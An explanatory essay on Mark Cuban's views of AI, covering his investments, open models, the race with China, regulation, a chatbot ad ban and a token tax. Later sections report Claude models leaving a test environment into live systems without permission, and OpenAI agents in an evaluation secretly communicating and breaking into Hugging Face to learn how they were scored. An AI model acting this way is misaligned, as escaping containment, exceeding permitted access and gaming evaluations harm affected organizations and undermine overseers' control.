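# Mark Cuban on AI regulation, open models and economic disruption

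## Who Mark Cuban is, what he owns in AI and how he thinks it works

Mark Cuban is an American entrepreneur and investor, best known as a longtime judge on *Shark Tank*, a television show where founders pitch their companies for money. He founded the computer company MicroSolutions, sold it in 1990, and then helped start AudioNet, an early internet streaming service that became Broadcast.com. Yahoo bought Broadcast.com for $5.7 billion in 1999, according to Masters of Scale's *Mark Cuban’s investment strategy in the world of AI*. A year later he bought the Dallas Mavericks basketball team. He has since left the show and sold control of the team, according to a *Wired* profile on Magzter, though Fortune (2025) still lists him as a part-owner.

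His main business now is Cost Plus Drugs, an online pharmacy that opened in January 2022. It began with a cold email in 2018 from Alex Oshmyansky, a radiologist who wanted to sell generic drugs for about what they cost. Cuban invested $250,000 and owned the company within two years. The pharmacy adds a flat 15% to what it pays for a medicine, and Cuban says in Semafor's *Mark Cuban’s next target* that it roughly breaks even. Many of his examples of what AI is good for come from this company.

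Much of what Cuban says about AI starts as a short post on X, often a reply to somebody else's clip. Most readers see these posts in press reports, such as Fortune's (2026) June article on public anger at AI. The reports can lack detail. *Mark Cuban says AI won't take your job anytime soon* (Fore, 2026) notes that he declined a reporter's request to expand on a February 2026 post. Index.vn's English account of a May 2026 post retells a Business Insider story and does not preserve the post's exact wording.

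Cuban explains his reasoning mostly in long interviews, such as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Mark Cuban* or the live podcast he taped in Paris on July 8, 2026 (photographed by DesignRush, 2026). Transcripts can contain errors. StationLM's *Mark Cuban* (2026), a transcript of his March 2026 talk with Big Technology Podcast host Alex Kantrowitz, renders the chatbot Claude as "Cloud" and "Clyde". Cuban also talks from memory, and details change between tellings. It makes sense to read a post alongside the nearest interview and to treat his numbers as illustrations.

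Nearly everything Cuban says about AI concerns large language models (LLMs), systems that learn from huge amounts of text and produce text, code or other output in response to requests. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. An LLM reads and writes in tokens, small units of text that are often parts of words, and its owner usually bills by the token. These are unrelated to crypto tokens. A model's parameters are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open model, also called an open-weight model, but outsiders can use a closed model only through its owner's service. Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction.

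### His stakes in AI companies

Cuban says he has backed five AI companies whose business touches his public arguments. The evidence for the stakes is uneven.

Matter Intelligence, a California startup, is building satellites with hyperspectral sensors, which record light in many narrow bands so that software can work out what a surface is made of. The company names Cuban in its announcement of a $12 million seed round, as do SpaceNews and Via Satellite (2024). It says its data will help AI models predict real-world events.

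Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is the Paris startup of Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist. It works on world models, which are AI systems trained, largely on video, to predict what happens next in a physical scene. Smith (2025) adds an understanding of physics and a lasting memory to LeCun's description. AMI raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, when it had no product or revenue, and VKTR lists Cuban among the individual investors.

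Lovable is a Swedish company that sells "vibe coding" software, which writes a program from a user's plain-language description. Fortune (2025) reported that it raised $330 million in December 2025 at a valuation of $6.6 billion. TNW's *Mark Cuban thinks Lovable and Replit can outlast the AI labs* (2026) calls Cuban an investor and notes that he has a stake in the claim.

Cuban told Rana el Kaliouby, who hosts the podcast Pioneers of AI, that he was the first investor in Synthesia, a British company that makes humanlike video avatars. Synthesia's funding announcements name him as an early investor. He said an avatar of him spoke Chinese on a big screen when the Mavericks visited China in 2019. His own statement is the only source for his stake in OpenEvidence, which runs an AI system that answers doctors' clinical questions. The company reported about 18 million consultations in December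 2025.

His portfolio extends beyond these five. He told el Kaliouby about a company that tracks athletes' gait to predict injuries, and a headline on Fortune's *Shark Tank* page mentions a Cuban-backed startup that records families' conversations with elderly relatives.

Several of his opinions would help these companies if people acted on them. In July 2026, on stage with Lovable's chief executive, Anton Osika, he argued that tools like Lovable can survive the frontier labs because they hold customers' data and handle tasks such as payments. Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 he urged creators to love AI because it makes failed experiments cheap, and Synthesia sells one way to run such experiments. He told Kantrowitz that healthcare is "a feature" for OpenAI and "not a product", and praised OpenEvidence for buying medical content that ChatGPT lacks. He did not mention a stake,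 if he had one by then. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Health two months before, and SiliconANGLE (2026) named it as a possible future competitor to OpenEvidence. The "millions of models" he forecasts in the a16z interview by Cuban and Torenberg (2025) would also suit a company like Lovable, which could choose cheap ones.

Other positions conflict with his financial interests. OpenEvidence is free to doctors and relies on advertising, so the ban he wants on ads in AI would take away its income if applied evenly. A tax on tokens would raise Lovable's costs if the labs passed it on. His doubts about AI replacing office workers don't help companies that sell automation. Self-interest explains some of what he says about particular firms, but it doesn't reliably predict the rules he wants.

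### A tool and not a mind

Cuban calls AI the most impactful technology yet, often while denying that it is intelligent. "AI is stupid," he said in January 2026, comparing it to a savant who remembers everything (Small, 2026, *Mark Cuban Says AI Is 'Stupid'*). In March, at the Dallas conference where Kantrowitz interviewed him, he described AI as another tool, like the PC and the internet, that doubters would regret ignoring, and predicted that within three years companies would be either great at AI or out of business. He told el Kaliouby that no AI will ever be sentient because evolution is not going away, but that reason does little to support the claim.

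This is consistent, since a tool can change everything without understanding what it does. But the way he uses AI makes "stupid" seem too strong a word. Dallas Innovates (2026) describes a weekly report that Claude makes for him, comparing Cost Plus's prices for its 25 most expensive drugs with those of competitors. He says it took 12 minutes to set up. He has also had AI draft a business plan, a parts list and a patent application for a shirt-button camera, and he runs legal questions through it before paying a lawyer. He says AI is improving exponentially. His advice on using it is more careful than the insult. In *Mark Cuban on AI powering new American Dream* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), he says talking to AI is like talking to a friend who seems to know a lot, so "you've still got to be careful and talk to an expert".

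### The sippy cup

Cuban's main argument for the limits of AI is that it does not know the consequences of its actions and will not for the foreseeable future. A two-year-old who pushes her sippy cup off her high chair knows that her mother will come running, and finds this hilarious, but a chatbot that gives someone bad advice, he told Kantrowitz, has no idea what will happen if the person takes it. He concludes that a business needs a person as a "buffer" who decides when to trust AI.

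Cuban's example has changed over time. *Mark Cuban says his puppy is ‘smarter than AI is today’* (Berger, 2024) describes an interview in which he used his dog Tucks, who he said can size up any new situation. He said that a phone with AI on it was "not going to have a clue" if he showed it a video, and he expected that to remain true for at least a decade. By February 2026 he had conceded a little, writing on X that agents "can tell you the sippy cup will fall" but have no idea of the context or of what comes next.

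Even the February version is overstated. Any current chatbot can describe what happens after a toddler pushes a cup off a high chair, including the spill, the parent's reaction and very likely the toddler throwing the cup again. People have often written about this scene, and LLMs learn from what people write. They therefore pass the test if it only requires a system to state the consequences.

His 2024 claim about video has held up less well. When he made it, Google's Gemini could already answer questions about video clips, and he had appeared in an advertisement for Gemini. A year or so later, he let users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, put him in their clips. He told el Kaliouby that they made four or five thousand. A friend saw one, a fake promotion for a Florida resort town, and wrote to suggest meeting there. In another, Cuban wins an Olympic somersault competition. "Sora knows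 how to make me do a somersault," he said. To make that clip, a model has to show a tumbling body moving from frame to frame in a way that viewers find believable, which requires at least a rough ability to predict what happens next.

A model that can generate a convincing clip is still far from being able to handle a real cup. In June 2026 the roboticist Martial Hebert told Fortune (2026) that picking one up involves the geometry of the scene, the motion of the hand and the physics of contact, which he called "much more complex than just predicting the next word in a sentence". This supports Cuban's view of AI's physical skill but not his view of its foresight in general, because most of the advice a business wants from AI doesn't involve handling objects.

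Kantrowitz raised a better objection on stage. Labs train models by rewarding the behavior they want, which is roughly how the child learns about the cup. Cuban answered that somebody has to define the goal first, which is easy in a game, where the possibilities are limited, but hard in life, where nobody has the full context. He said that if you ask an AI how the war in Iran will turn out, the answer is useless.

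The point about goals is good. A system trained on a badly chosen reward will learn the wrong thing, and businesses have many goals that nobody has written down. The war is a bad example, though. Neither the toddler nor most experts can predict it, so it does not show a difference between people and machines.

The argument still holds as a point about feedback. The child sees the cup land and remembers, but a chatbot usually gets no information about whether its advice worked. This has more to do with how people use the models than with what the models can represent, and agents already narrow the gap. Cuban's favorite example is Rebel Cheese, a vegan cheese company from *Shark Tank*. Its agent photographs each box before shipping, works out what the carrier should charge, compares that with the invoice and files for a credit when the two differ. Cuban says this saves $50,000 a month without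 human involvement. The agent works because the goal is clear and mistakes do little harm. When the goal is unclear and mistakes could do more harm, his advice to keep a person in between is sound, whether or not the model is dumber than a two-year-old.

### The same question, different answers

In May 2026 Cuban said AI's biggest weakness was that two people can ask it the same question and get different answers. Ordinary software returns the same result for the same input, but he said there is currently no way to make AI do so. If a company uses AI to judge finances or handle customer data, a small change in the response could reverse a decision.

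Answers vary because, at each step, an LLM assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a model deciding whether to approve a loan gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%. Two people who ask the same question will get opposite answers 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If the software always picks the more likely token, both get "yes".

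"No way" is too strong, because whoever runs a model can switch off the random draw. Small differences may remain on a shared service, where rounding in the arithmetic can depend on how the servers group requests, but a company that runs an open model on its own machines can remove nearly all of them. The repeatable answer can still be wrong. Two employees who word the same question differently can also still get conflicting answers, which is probably the more common problem in an office. The variety is welcome for brainstorming or advertising copy.

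Cuban also complains that AI cannot say "I don't know". He told el Kaliouby that the best it can do is apply a threshold, so that it declines to answer if there is, say, a 20% chance that it is wrong. He does not count this as knowing that it doesn't know. He may be right, but a business could still do a lot with such a system if the answers it rated 20% likely to be wrong were in fact wrong about one time in five. Cuban doesn't discuss how accurate these estimates are.

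### The bet on world models

Cuban thinks solving the sippy-cup problem will take a different kind of AI. He told Kantrowitz that today's models rely on text and pictures and "not really video". He expects world models, which he calls a "worldview" approach, to supersede what Claude and Grok do now. Dallas Innovates' *The Last Word* connects this forecast to his satellite investment, which he brought up himself. AMI, which had announced its funding three weeks earlier, did not come up.

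He had explained this more fully to el Kaliouby some months before. He said that newcomers have no hope of competing with the big general-purpose models, and that the opportunity is in video and in "the laws of the universe". He was unimpressed by startups that film people folding sheets so robots can copy them, but was interested in a company that measures what an object is made of and how it moves, and uses the relationship between the two to predict what comes next. He also considers humanoid robots a waste, because a house designed for robots might work better with something like a flying spider.

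One of his arguments for the bet is weak. He says an LLM could never have come up with E = mc² because that requires understanding the physical world. But Einstein worked from published theory and thought experiments rather than by watching objects move, and those are among the parts of physics closest to text.

Hebert's point about the cup is a stronger reason than AMI's funding to expect world models to matter, at least for robots. Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) describes AMI's aim as technology that handles the real world better than products like ChatGPT. The size of the round shows that rich investors find this plausible, but not that AMI can do it.

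"Supersede" is the doubtful part of the forecast. Hebert expects some of the advances behind chatbots to carry over into the software that controls robots. If so, the two kinds of system may well merge, and the frontier labs would be well placed to build the result. Cuban partly concedes this when he says that Anthropic may have to move toward world models too. He could lose the money he invested in AMI even if he is right about the technology.

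## Whether to restrict AI models: open release, the race with China and fear of catastrophe

Cuban thinks AI is a powerful tool with no mind of its own, and since 2024 he has argued that governments should not hold back the companies that build it. He first cited competition as the reason, then China, and then public panic.

### Open release as a business choice

One weekend in March 2024, the investors Vinod Khosla and Marc Andreessen argued on X about open models (Confino, 2024, *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*). Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, asked whether Andreessen would "open source the Manhattan Project". Cuban joined the argument, and Fridman asked him about it on his podcast that spring.

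Cuban said he was "for sure" in favor of open release, but that nobody should force companies into it. He thought it was a smart choice for Meta, which was then giving its models away, and a business decision for everybody else. He expected more companies to choose it over time and compared AI to early computing. Digital Equipment and IBM sold large machines that ran only software written for them. Then the PC arrived with MS-DOS and Windows, and anyone could buy a program off the shelf. He thought cheaper training would do something similar for AI.

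The history doesn't quite support him. Microsoft kept the code of MS-DOS and Windows to itself, and both systems spread because they ran on nearly everybody's machines. That is an argument for common standards, and a closed model that is cheap and available everywhere could become one too. Falling costs make it easier to give a model away, but the most capable models are still very expensive to train, and their owners would lose the most by releasing them for free.

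Cuban rejected the comparison to the Manhattan Project, saying, "I'm not buying that at all." He called himself an optimist but conceded that "a lot of scary shit" could happen, especially in the military. He then returned to his forecast of many models without explaining where he thinks the comparison fails.

Khosla's comparison of AI models to nuclear bombs fails in places. Someone with the design of a bomb still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments can guard, and hospitals and businesses can use a model but not a bomb. But the point about uranium also works against Cuban, because a downloaded model is already finished, runs on rented computers and costs almost nothing to copy. Khosla exaggerated the damage that a 2024 model could do, but if anything he understated how easily a model spreads.

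### Millions of models

Cuban told Fridman that there would be "millions and tens of millions of models". He gave the example of hospitals such as the Mayo Clinic and MD Anderson, a cancer center in Houston, which built their reputations on their doctors' knowledge. He thinks it would be "business suicide" for them to hand that knowledge to ChatGPT or Gemini, and he expects them to run their own models and license them.

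He gave more detail on this forecast in September 2025, when Erik Torenberg interviewed him for *Mark Cuban on the NBA, Cost Plus Drugs*, published by a16z, Andreessen's firm. He said a researcher who publishes or patents a discovery is "an idiot" because a language model will absorb it at once. He thinks a hospital should keep its findings private and either train a model on them or let the frontier labs bid for access, because the labs are in a "death war" and need all the data they can get. Since nobody can consult a million models, he expects other programs to pick the right ones for each task. He had also advised someone in the Trump administration to keep funding research grants and sell the labs access to the results.

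According to TBPN Digest's *Mark Cuban warns that ads inside AI responses will be manipulative* (2025), a summary of an August 2025 interview, Cuban thought that only five or six big labs would survive as sources like Reddit and the *New York Times* demanded payment, while the number of specialized models grew.

The forecast quickly came true if every model file is counted. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, passed one million models in 2024. Most of these were made by taking one of a much smaller number of open models and training it a little further for some purpose. A hospital would probably also start with an open model, which somebody else had spent a fortune to build, and train it on its own records.

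Cuban told Fridman that a technique called "mixture of experts" shows how people could connect their expertise, but he seems to have misunderstood the term. It describes a single model in which a small component sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. The developer normally trains the subnetworks together, and none of them holds a particular doctor's or hospital's knowledge in a form that could be licensed.

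He is also wrong about patents. Inventors have to publish the details of an invention to patent it, but the patent lets its owner stop others from making or selling the invention, even if AI models have been trained on the text. Some hospitals might still benefit from secrecy, but other doctors couldn't check or build on the hospitals' findings.

The commercial part of the forecast is stronger. Labs can't scrape data that a hospital keeps on its own servers, so the hospital can charge for it. But a new general model may beat the hospital's own model within months, even without that data. Cuban said people he had talked to at Microsoft and Meta disagreed with him and expected institutions to simply hand the information over. So far, most people use a handful of general chatbots for nearly everything, including medical questions.

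### The race with China

In June 2024 Cuban argued that the regulation sought by the government and by investors in closed models would hand the lead in AI to China. That September, while he was backing Kamala Harris for president, a CNBC interviewer asked him whether it was a mistake for the federal government to favor certain investments. "Whoever wins AI has the best military," Cuban replied, and he warned that "we cannot lose that battle, or we lose everything", including the strength of the currency (Ma, 2024, *Mark Cuban warns the U.S. must win the AI race*). So Cuban wanted the government to spend more on AI and to restrict it less.

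It is harder to reconcile with what he had told Fridman a few months earlier. If AI decides who has the best military, Khosla's question of why American companies should be allowed to publish their models where China can download them still needs an answer.

The best answer is probably that China can build its own models. In July 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open model that rivals those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Closing American models would not have prevented that, and more of the world's developers would have ended up building on Chinese ones.

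David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, used Kimi K3 in a post to make much the same case that Cuban had made in 2024. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed that the government should be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) presents the post as a possible reply to Anthropic, arguing that Kimi K3 is what happens while America builds approval processes that China will never go through.

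But Anthropic had only proposed a gate, and Moonshot must have started work on Kimi K3 well before that. China caught up while American labs faced no such gate, so Kimi K3 isn't evidence that gates let China catch up. Gates could still delay American labs, but a two-week test would delay them far less than a license that takes a year, and "regulation" in Cuban's argument covers both. He also doesn't say what winning would mean. If the lead can change hands every few months, a short delay matters less than "we lose everything" suggests.

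Kimi K3 also set off a dispute over whether Washington should restrict Chinese open models. Constantin (2026), in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*, reported that nearly 200 startups had warned that a ban would kill hundreds of startups and hand the market to Anthropic. On July 24, dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI, released a letter opposing curbs on open models. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Microsoft's Satya Nadella signed it.

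Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered three days later that his company had "never advocated for a ban", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). But he wanted mandatory safety tests for all models, open and closed, before release, and policies to slow China down. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, asked whether the labs were sincere, which is a fair question because they lose customers to cheap Chinese models. News coverage of the dispute does not seem to include any comment from Cuban.

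A ban might not achieve much anyway. Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* points out that the United States can decide which models its companies distribute, buy or support, but a published model file is "nearly impossible to contain". A ban would mostly restrict law-abiding American businesses, including many that would otherwise build the specialized models Cuban predicts.

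### Waiting for harm to appear

In October 2025 Axios asked Cuban which AI policies he would create if he were a lawmaker. "I'd rather deal with what we see coming out," he said in *Why Mark Cuban says AI is "the great democratizer"* (2025). He said the government should step in if something a company did proved dangerous, and not "put roadblocks up front". His "greater fear" was regulatory capture, in which the companies with the biggest models get rules that protect them and punish everyone else.

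This fear was common among investors before Cuban voiced it. Fortune (2023) reported a warning by the venture capitalist Bill Gurley and quoted Andreessen on a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". OpenAI's Sam Altman had told lawmakers that he did not want to slow down startups or open-source efforts, but that they would still have to "comply with things". His colleague Ilya Sutskever predicted that within a few years everyone would see that opening powerful models was unwise. But Sutskever admitted that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for keeping OpenAI's work closed, which is close to what Cuban suspects.

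Regulatory capture doesn't require bad faith. If a safety test costs $5 million per model, a frontier lab can easily afford it, but a startup with $3 million in the bank can't. Lawmakers can avoid much of this problem by requiring tests only for models that were very expensive to train. The events of July 2026 only partly fit Cuban's fear. OpenAI lobbied against limits on open models, and the tests that Anthropic wants would apply to Anthropic too.

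Taken together, Cuban's statements from 2024 and 2025 make a single argument. He holds that many competing builders will get more out of AI than a few would, and that rules made in advance slow down small builders, protect big ones and help China. If something goes wrong, the government can act then. The argument depends mostly on this last claim, because without it the others show only that rules have drawbacks.

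Whether it is wise to wait depends on how bad the harm would be and whether anyone could undo it. Suppose a rule costs companies $1 billion and cuts the chance of some accident from 1% to 0.5%. If the accident would do $20 billion of damage, the rule prevents $100 million of damage on average, which is less than it costs. It is then better to wait, clean up if necessary and write a rule that fits what happened. If the accident would do $1 trillion of damage, the rule prevents $5 billion on average and is worth its cost. Waiting cannot work if the accident would kill everyone, because no one would be left to write a rule afterward.

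Closed models suit Cuban's approach fairly well. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had entered real organizations' live systems without permission because an outside test environment had been misconfigured. It then added software that detects and blocks attempts to leave such environments, according to 凤凰网's *亿万富翁投资人马克·库班：抵御失控智能体就像防蟑螂，可以用AI“喷药”* (2026), a Chinese retelling of a Business Insider story. Anthropic could do this because it runs Claude itself, so it can change the model, watch how people use it or switch it off.

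Foundation Capital, which favors open release, concedes that open models "can't be recalled" and that users can remove their safeguards. This is the main weakness in Cuban's position. He likes open release and wants to act only after harm appears, but open release takes away much of the power to act by then.

There are decent replies to the case against open release. Foundation Capital says closed models are not safe by default, since intruders can breach them and outsiders have less opportunity to test them. Governments can also limit some of the damage without restricting models, for example by getting companies to fix the software that a model has learned to attack. And releasing a model adds little danger if existing open models can already do everything it can.

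These replies work for most models, but not for the first open model that can do something new and very harmful. The only good time to test for that is before release. Such a test would be a roadblock in Cuban's sense, though a much smaller one than a ban.

### Swarms of agents and social media

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated and reported in August that agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had been communicating, and that hundreds of them had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* (2026) used the incident to explain why experts worry about agents that share information.

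By mid-September the argument had become much wider. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic, warning of human extinction. Amodei had warned that swarms of agents could take over the internet within a year and had called for a slowdown, which Altman and Elon Musk supported. Trump called fears of an AI apocalypse a "hoax".

Cuban joined the debate on September 15 with a series of posts on X. He saw "far greater risk" in what people do in response to social media than in what swarms of agents will do. He complained that algorithms amplify hostility to AI far more than enthusiasm for it, and that Meta and Google will use the money they make from this hostility to pay for their own AI. TechSpot's *Mark Cuban says social media-fueled AI backlash poses a bigger threat* (2026) adds that he was not calling for a halt to AI development and did not think one was possible.

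The reports don't make clear what he is afraid people will do. Violence against AI companies, bad laws and protests that block data centers would be very different risks. He also offered no measurements to support his claim about the algorithms. One of his arguments was a joke that OpenAI and Anthropic, for all their power, can't work out how to make their own message go viral. But a lab that secretly manipulated social media to make people like AI would cause a scandal, so its failure to do so is weak evidence of what its models can do.

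The alarm can also be explained without social media. The Hugging Face break-in was real, and some of the loudest warnings came from people who build these systems. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10%. This was his personal judgment, and he considers current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Nobody can check such an estimate against a track record. But Cuban's comparison holds only if the estimate is far too high, since it is hard to think of a public reaction to social media that would be worse than a 10% chance of extinction.

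The reasons he has given for his confidence are weak. TBPN Digest's *Mark Cuban on AI agents replacing SaaS, humanoid robot skepticism* (2026), a summary of a March interview, says he finds *Terminator* scenarios implausible because AI that relies on video needs too much bandwidth. That may be a problem for an army of robots, but agents that break into computers mostly send text, which needs very little. His sippy-cup argument is not reassuring either, because if agents really have no idea what will happen after they act, that is a reason to be more careful about what thousands of them can access.

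Cuban's September posts are also hard to reconcile with the rule he gave Axios, which was to wait until a company does something dangerous and then deal with it. By September 2026 a company had done so. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, argued for outlawing large swarms because a person can keep track of perhaps ten agents at most. That is roughly what Cuban's rule would call for, although Davenport himself wants AI development to slow down. A limit anywhere near ten would be far too strict. Davenport mentions that OpenAI had just put about 10,000 agents to work on a mathematical problem, which posed little danger. A rule about which systems a swarm can reach makes more sense than a rule about its size. Either would respond to something that had already happened, and neither would require anyone to stop AI development.

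Some others agreed with Cuban. Huang praised Trump for seeing through the complexity. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, agreed that the press was obsessed with doomsday, but objected for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks the obsession distracts people from the fact that America's regulators no longer work. That argument is awkward for Cuban, because a policy of dealing with harm after it appears needs regulators who can do so. By contrast, Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, concluded that people should be afraid and governments should regulate aggressively.

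In a Reuters interview in Nashville on October 23, Cuban said he was "not a doomer at all". He compared agents that attack computer systems to cockroaches, which find a way into a house even after someone has sprayed it. 凤凰网 reports that he often asks security experts whether AI has invented any new kind of attack, and that they tell him it hasn't and just makes far more attempts. He said defenders can respond with AI of their own.

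A large group of agents can be likely to get into a system even when each agent is unlikely to succeed. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance and 1,000 try independently, the chance that at least one gets in is 63%. With 5,000 agents, it is above 99%. Real agents can do better because they can tell one another what they have tried. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been communicating.

Cuban may still be right about defense. A company can have its own agents search its software for holes before anyone else sees it, and every hole it closes is closed to all attackers. But it has to find the holes that matter and get the fix onto every machine, while an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. EconoTimes' *Mark Cuban Says AI Could Raise Cyberattack Volume Through Brute Force* (2026) notes that the press accounts of his remarks gave no test results for AI defenses.

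## Two rules he has proposed: no advertising in chatbots and a tax on tokens

In July 2025, Cuban asked Washington to ban advertising in chatbots, and in May 2026 he proposed a federal tax on tokens. But he also told Axios in October 2025 that he didn't want to put roadblocks in front of AI companies.

### The ban on advertising

On July 26, 2025, the week the Trump administration published a plan to loosen AI regulation, Cuban wrote on X to David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser. His "one request" was to make it illegal for AI models to offer advertising. He also wanted close scrutiny of referral fees, which a seller pays to whoever sends it a customer. He didn't want "algorithms designed to maximize revenue" to drive what chatbots say. Chatbots were already recommending brands, he wrote, "and we don't know if they are getting paid for it". Neowin's *Mark Cuban says it should be illegal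 to put ads on AI* reports that he then softened the request to allow ads that are clearly labeled and completely separate from the conversation.

Cuban's fear about ads in chatbots is reasonable. If a company rewarded its model during training for responses that led to a sale, the model would learn to bring up products and favor the ones that earn the company money, even if nobody told it to. A chatbot can also give a single recommendation in the same helpful tone it uses for everything else, while a search engine shows its ads in a list next to other links. People ask chatbots about things like illness and debt.

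The randomness in chatbots' answers would help hide the bias. Suppose a chatbot chooses between two equally good mattresses, and it recommends one of them 50% of the time before its manufacturer starts paying and 55% of the time afterward. No customer would notice, and a tester would have to ask the question about 1,600 times before the deal and 1,600 times after it to have a good chance of detecting the change. Even then, the tester wouldn't know whether the money had caused it.

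Cuban had already seen ads mislead people who trusted a familiar service. He told Fridman in 2024 that anyone who searched Google for "Shark Tank keto gummies" used to get one scam ad after another. Elderly people emailed him to ask why the gummies weren't working and why the sellers kept charging them after they tried to cancel. He worked with Google on a fix, but it took a while for anyone to realize that Google's staff saw a different page from everyone else. Google labels its ads, and people were still misled, which is a reason to doubt that labels in a chatbot would be enough.

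In the same interview he said that "the person who controls the algorithm controls the world". He was talking about Putin's Russia, social media and cable news, and worried about people who get all their information from one platform. The worry applies at least as well to chatbots, which can replace a dozen sources with one answer. At the time he was working on a tool that would put a question to 30 AI models so that people could compare the answers. That might help with a question about vaccines, but few people will read 30 answers about an ordinary purchase such as a mattress.

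### Whether users would punish a dishonest chatbot

In July 2026 Cuban argued that chatbots have to stay truthful or lose their users. He had told Fridman much the same thing two years earlier, after Google's Gemini produced images of a Black George Washington. Fridman worried that the politics of Google's staff would influence its products. Cuban replied that Google had billions of customers and would not ignore its financial interest, and that outsiders would now look for bias the way they look for software bugs.

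This argument weakens the case for a ban. If users abandon a chatbot that misleads them, a company that sells its chatbot's recommendations will lose more than it earns, and the government doesn't need to intervene.

Cuban could answer that users only punish what they can see, such as the wrong picture of Washington, and that almost nobody can tell when a chatbot recommends a mattress slightly too often. Neowin reports that he also expects the biggest labs to fight for a winner-take-all market by bundling free versions with phones and broadband. People rarely replace an app that came with their phone, so they might keep using a chatbot even if they had doubts about it.

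That is a good argument for a rule against hidden payments, but it doesn't justify banning every ad. Many people can't or won't pay for a subscription, and ads can give them a better model than they would otherwise get. American law already treats an undisclosed paid endorsement as deceptive, and it would be odd if a company could avoid that rule by having a chatbot make the endorsement.

Most chatbots carried no ads when Cuban wrote his post. OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in February 2026, for American adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid one. Its stated rules are close to what Cuban said he could accept. It labels the ads, places them below the answer and says they don't influence what ChatGPT writes. Anthropic said the same month that Claude would stay free of ads.

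Anyone can check the label and the placement, but only someone with access to how OpenAI trains and runs the model can check the promise about influence. A company that keeps this promise still earns more when conversations are longer or turn to shopping, because it can show more ads. It might train its chatbot to keep people talking without favoring any advertiser. Cuban's original complaint covered this, since he objected to revenue driving "interactions" as well as output, but his concession about labels doesn't address it.

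His request to examine referral fees got less attention than the ban and is probably the better idea. A rule could require companies to disclose every payment tied to a recommendation and let an auditor see what they reward in training. This would help show who is paying, which he says nobody knows. It would also let OpenEvidence, the medical company in which he says he has a stake, keep its ads.

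### What a token tax would raise

Cuban proposed the token tax on X in mid-May 2026. Companies that sell access to AI would pay the federal government less than 50 cents per million tokens they process. BeInCrypto's *Shark Tank Billionaire Mark Cuban Proposes Federal AI Token Tax* compares it to a sales tax and reports that open models and local use would be exempt. Digital Today describes local use as people running models on personal devices, so it is unclear whether a bank running a closed model on its own servers would pay. Cuban wanted the tax to make AI companies more efficient and to help pay down the federal debt or fund programs that deal with disruption from AI.

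Cuban expected the token tax to raise about $10 billion a year at first, growing 30 to 100 times over a decade, according to Basu (2026) in *Billionaire Mark Cuban Says Crypto's Biggest Players Now Want More Regulation*. At the full rate of 50 cents per million tokens, raising $10 billion would take 20 quadrillion tokens. The Substack writer ranbeer, in *Taxing the Machine*, puts the volume in late 2025 at about 1.5 quadrillion tokens a month, or 18 quadrillion a year, which would bring in about $9 billion.

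The volume figure is rough and covers only the market in which businesses connect their own software to a model. Google said in October 2025 that it alone was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across its products. But many of the world's tokens go to people outside the United States or come from open models, which Cuban would exempt. His $10 billion estimate is about the right size for a first guess.

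At first, the tax would do very little for the debt, covering less than four days of interest. The later figures, $300 billion to $1 trillion a year, would matter a great deal, but to reach them, the number of taxed tokens would have to grow by 40% to 58% a year for ten years. That is plausible given how quickly AI use is growing, but only if Congress leaves the rate alone while tokens get cheaper. Benzinga's *Mark Cuban Said He Was 'Crucified' For Backing Crypto Regulation* reports that critics also told Cuban the government wouldn't use the money to pay down debt. They have a point, because even if a law reserved the money for debt, Congress could borrow more for something else.

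### Who would pay

A 50-cent tax would raise the price of cheaper models by a much larger percentage. In late 2025 Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens of output from Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, charged 42 cents for the same amount of output from its open model V3.2. The tax would have added 2% to Anthropic's price and 119% to DeepSeek's.

If Cuban's exemption covers open models that a company hosts for paying customers, DeepSeek's model would be exempt. The tax would then fall mainly on cheap closed models, which businesses use for bulk work like sorting emails. It might double the price of those models, while a law firm that uses the most expensive model would hardly notice the increase.

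David Friedman objected to the token tax in a Substack reply to Cuban, summarized in The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026). He argues that a million tokens of spam would be taxed the same as a million tokens of valuable legal analysis. Text in Mandarin takes two to three times as many tokens as the same text in English, and some less common languages take 10 to 15 times as many, so their speakers would pay more tax for the same work. Friedman also says token prices have fallen about 200-fold a year for two years, so a fixed tax would soon exceed the price.

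That rate of decline is believable for the price of matching a fixed level of performance, but not for the price of the best models. The AI Daily Brief itself describes companies cutting back on experiments because token prices are rising. Friedman's conclusion holds even if prices fall far more slowly. If they fell 10-fold a year, a model that costs $25 per million tokens today would cost 25 cents in two years, and the tax would be twice that price.

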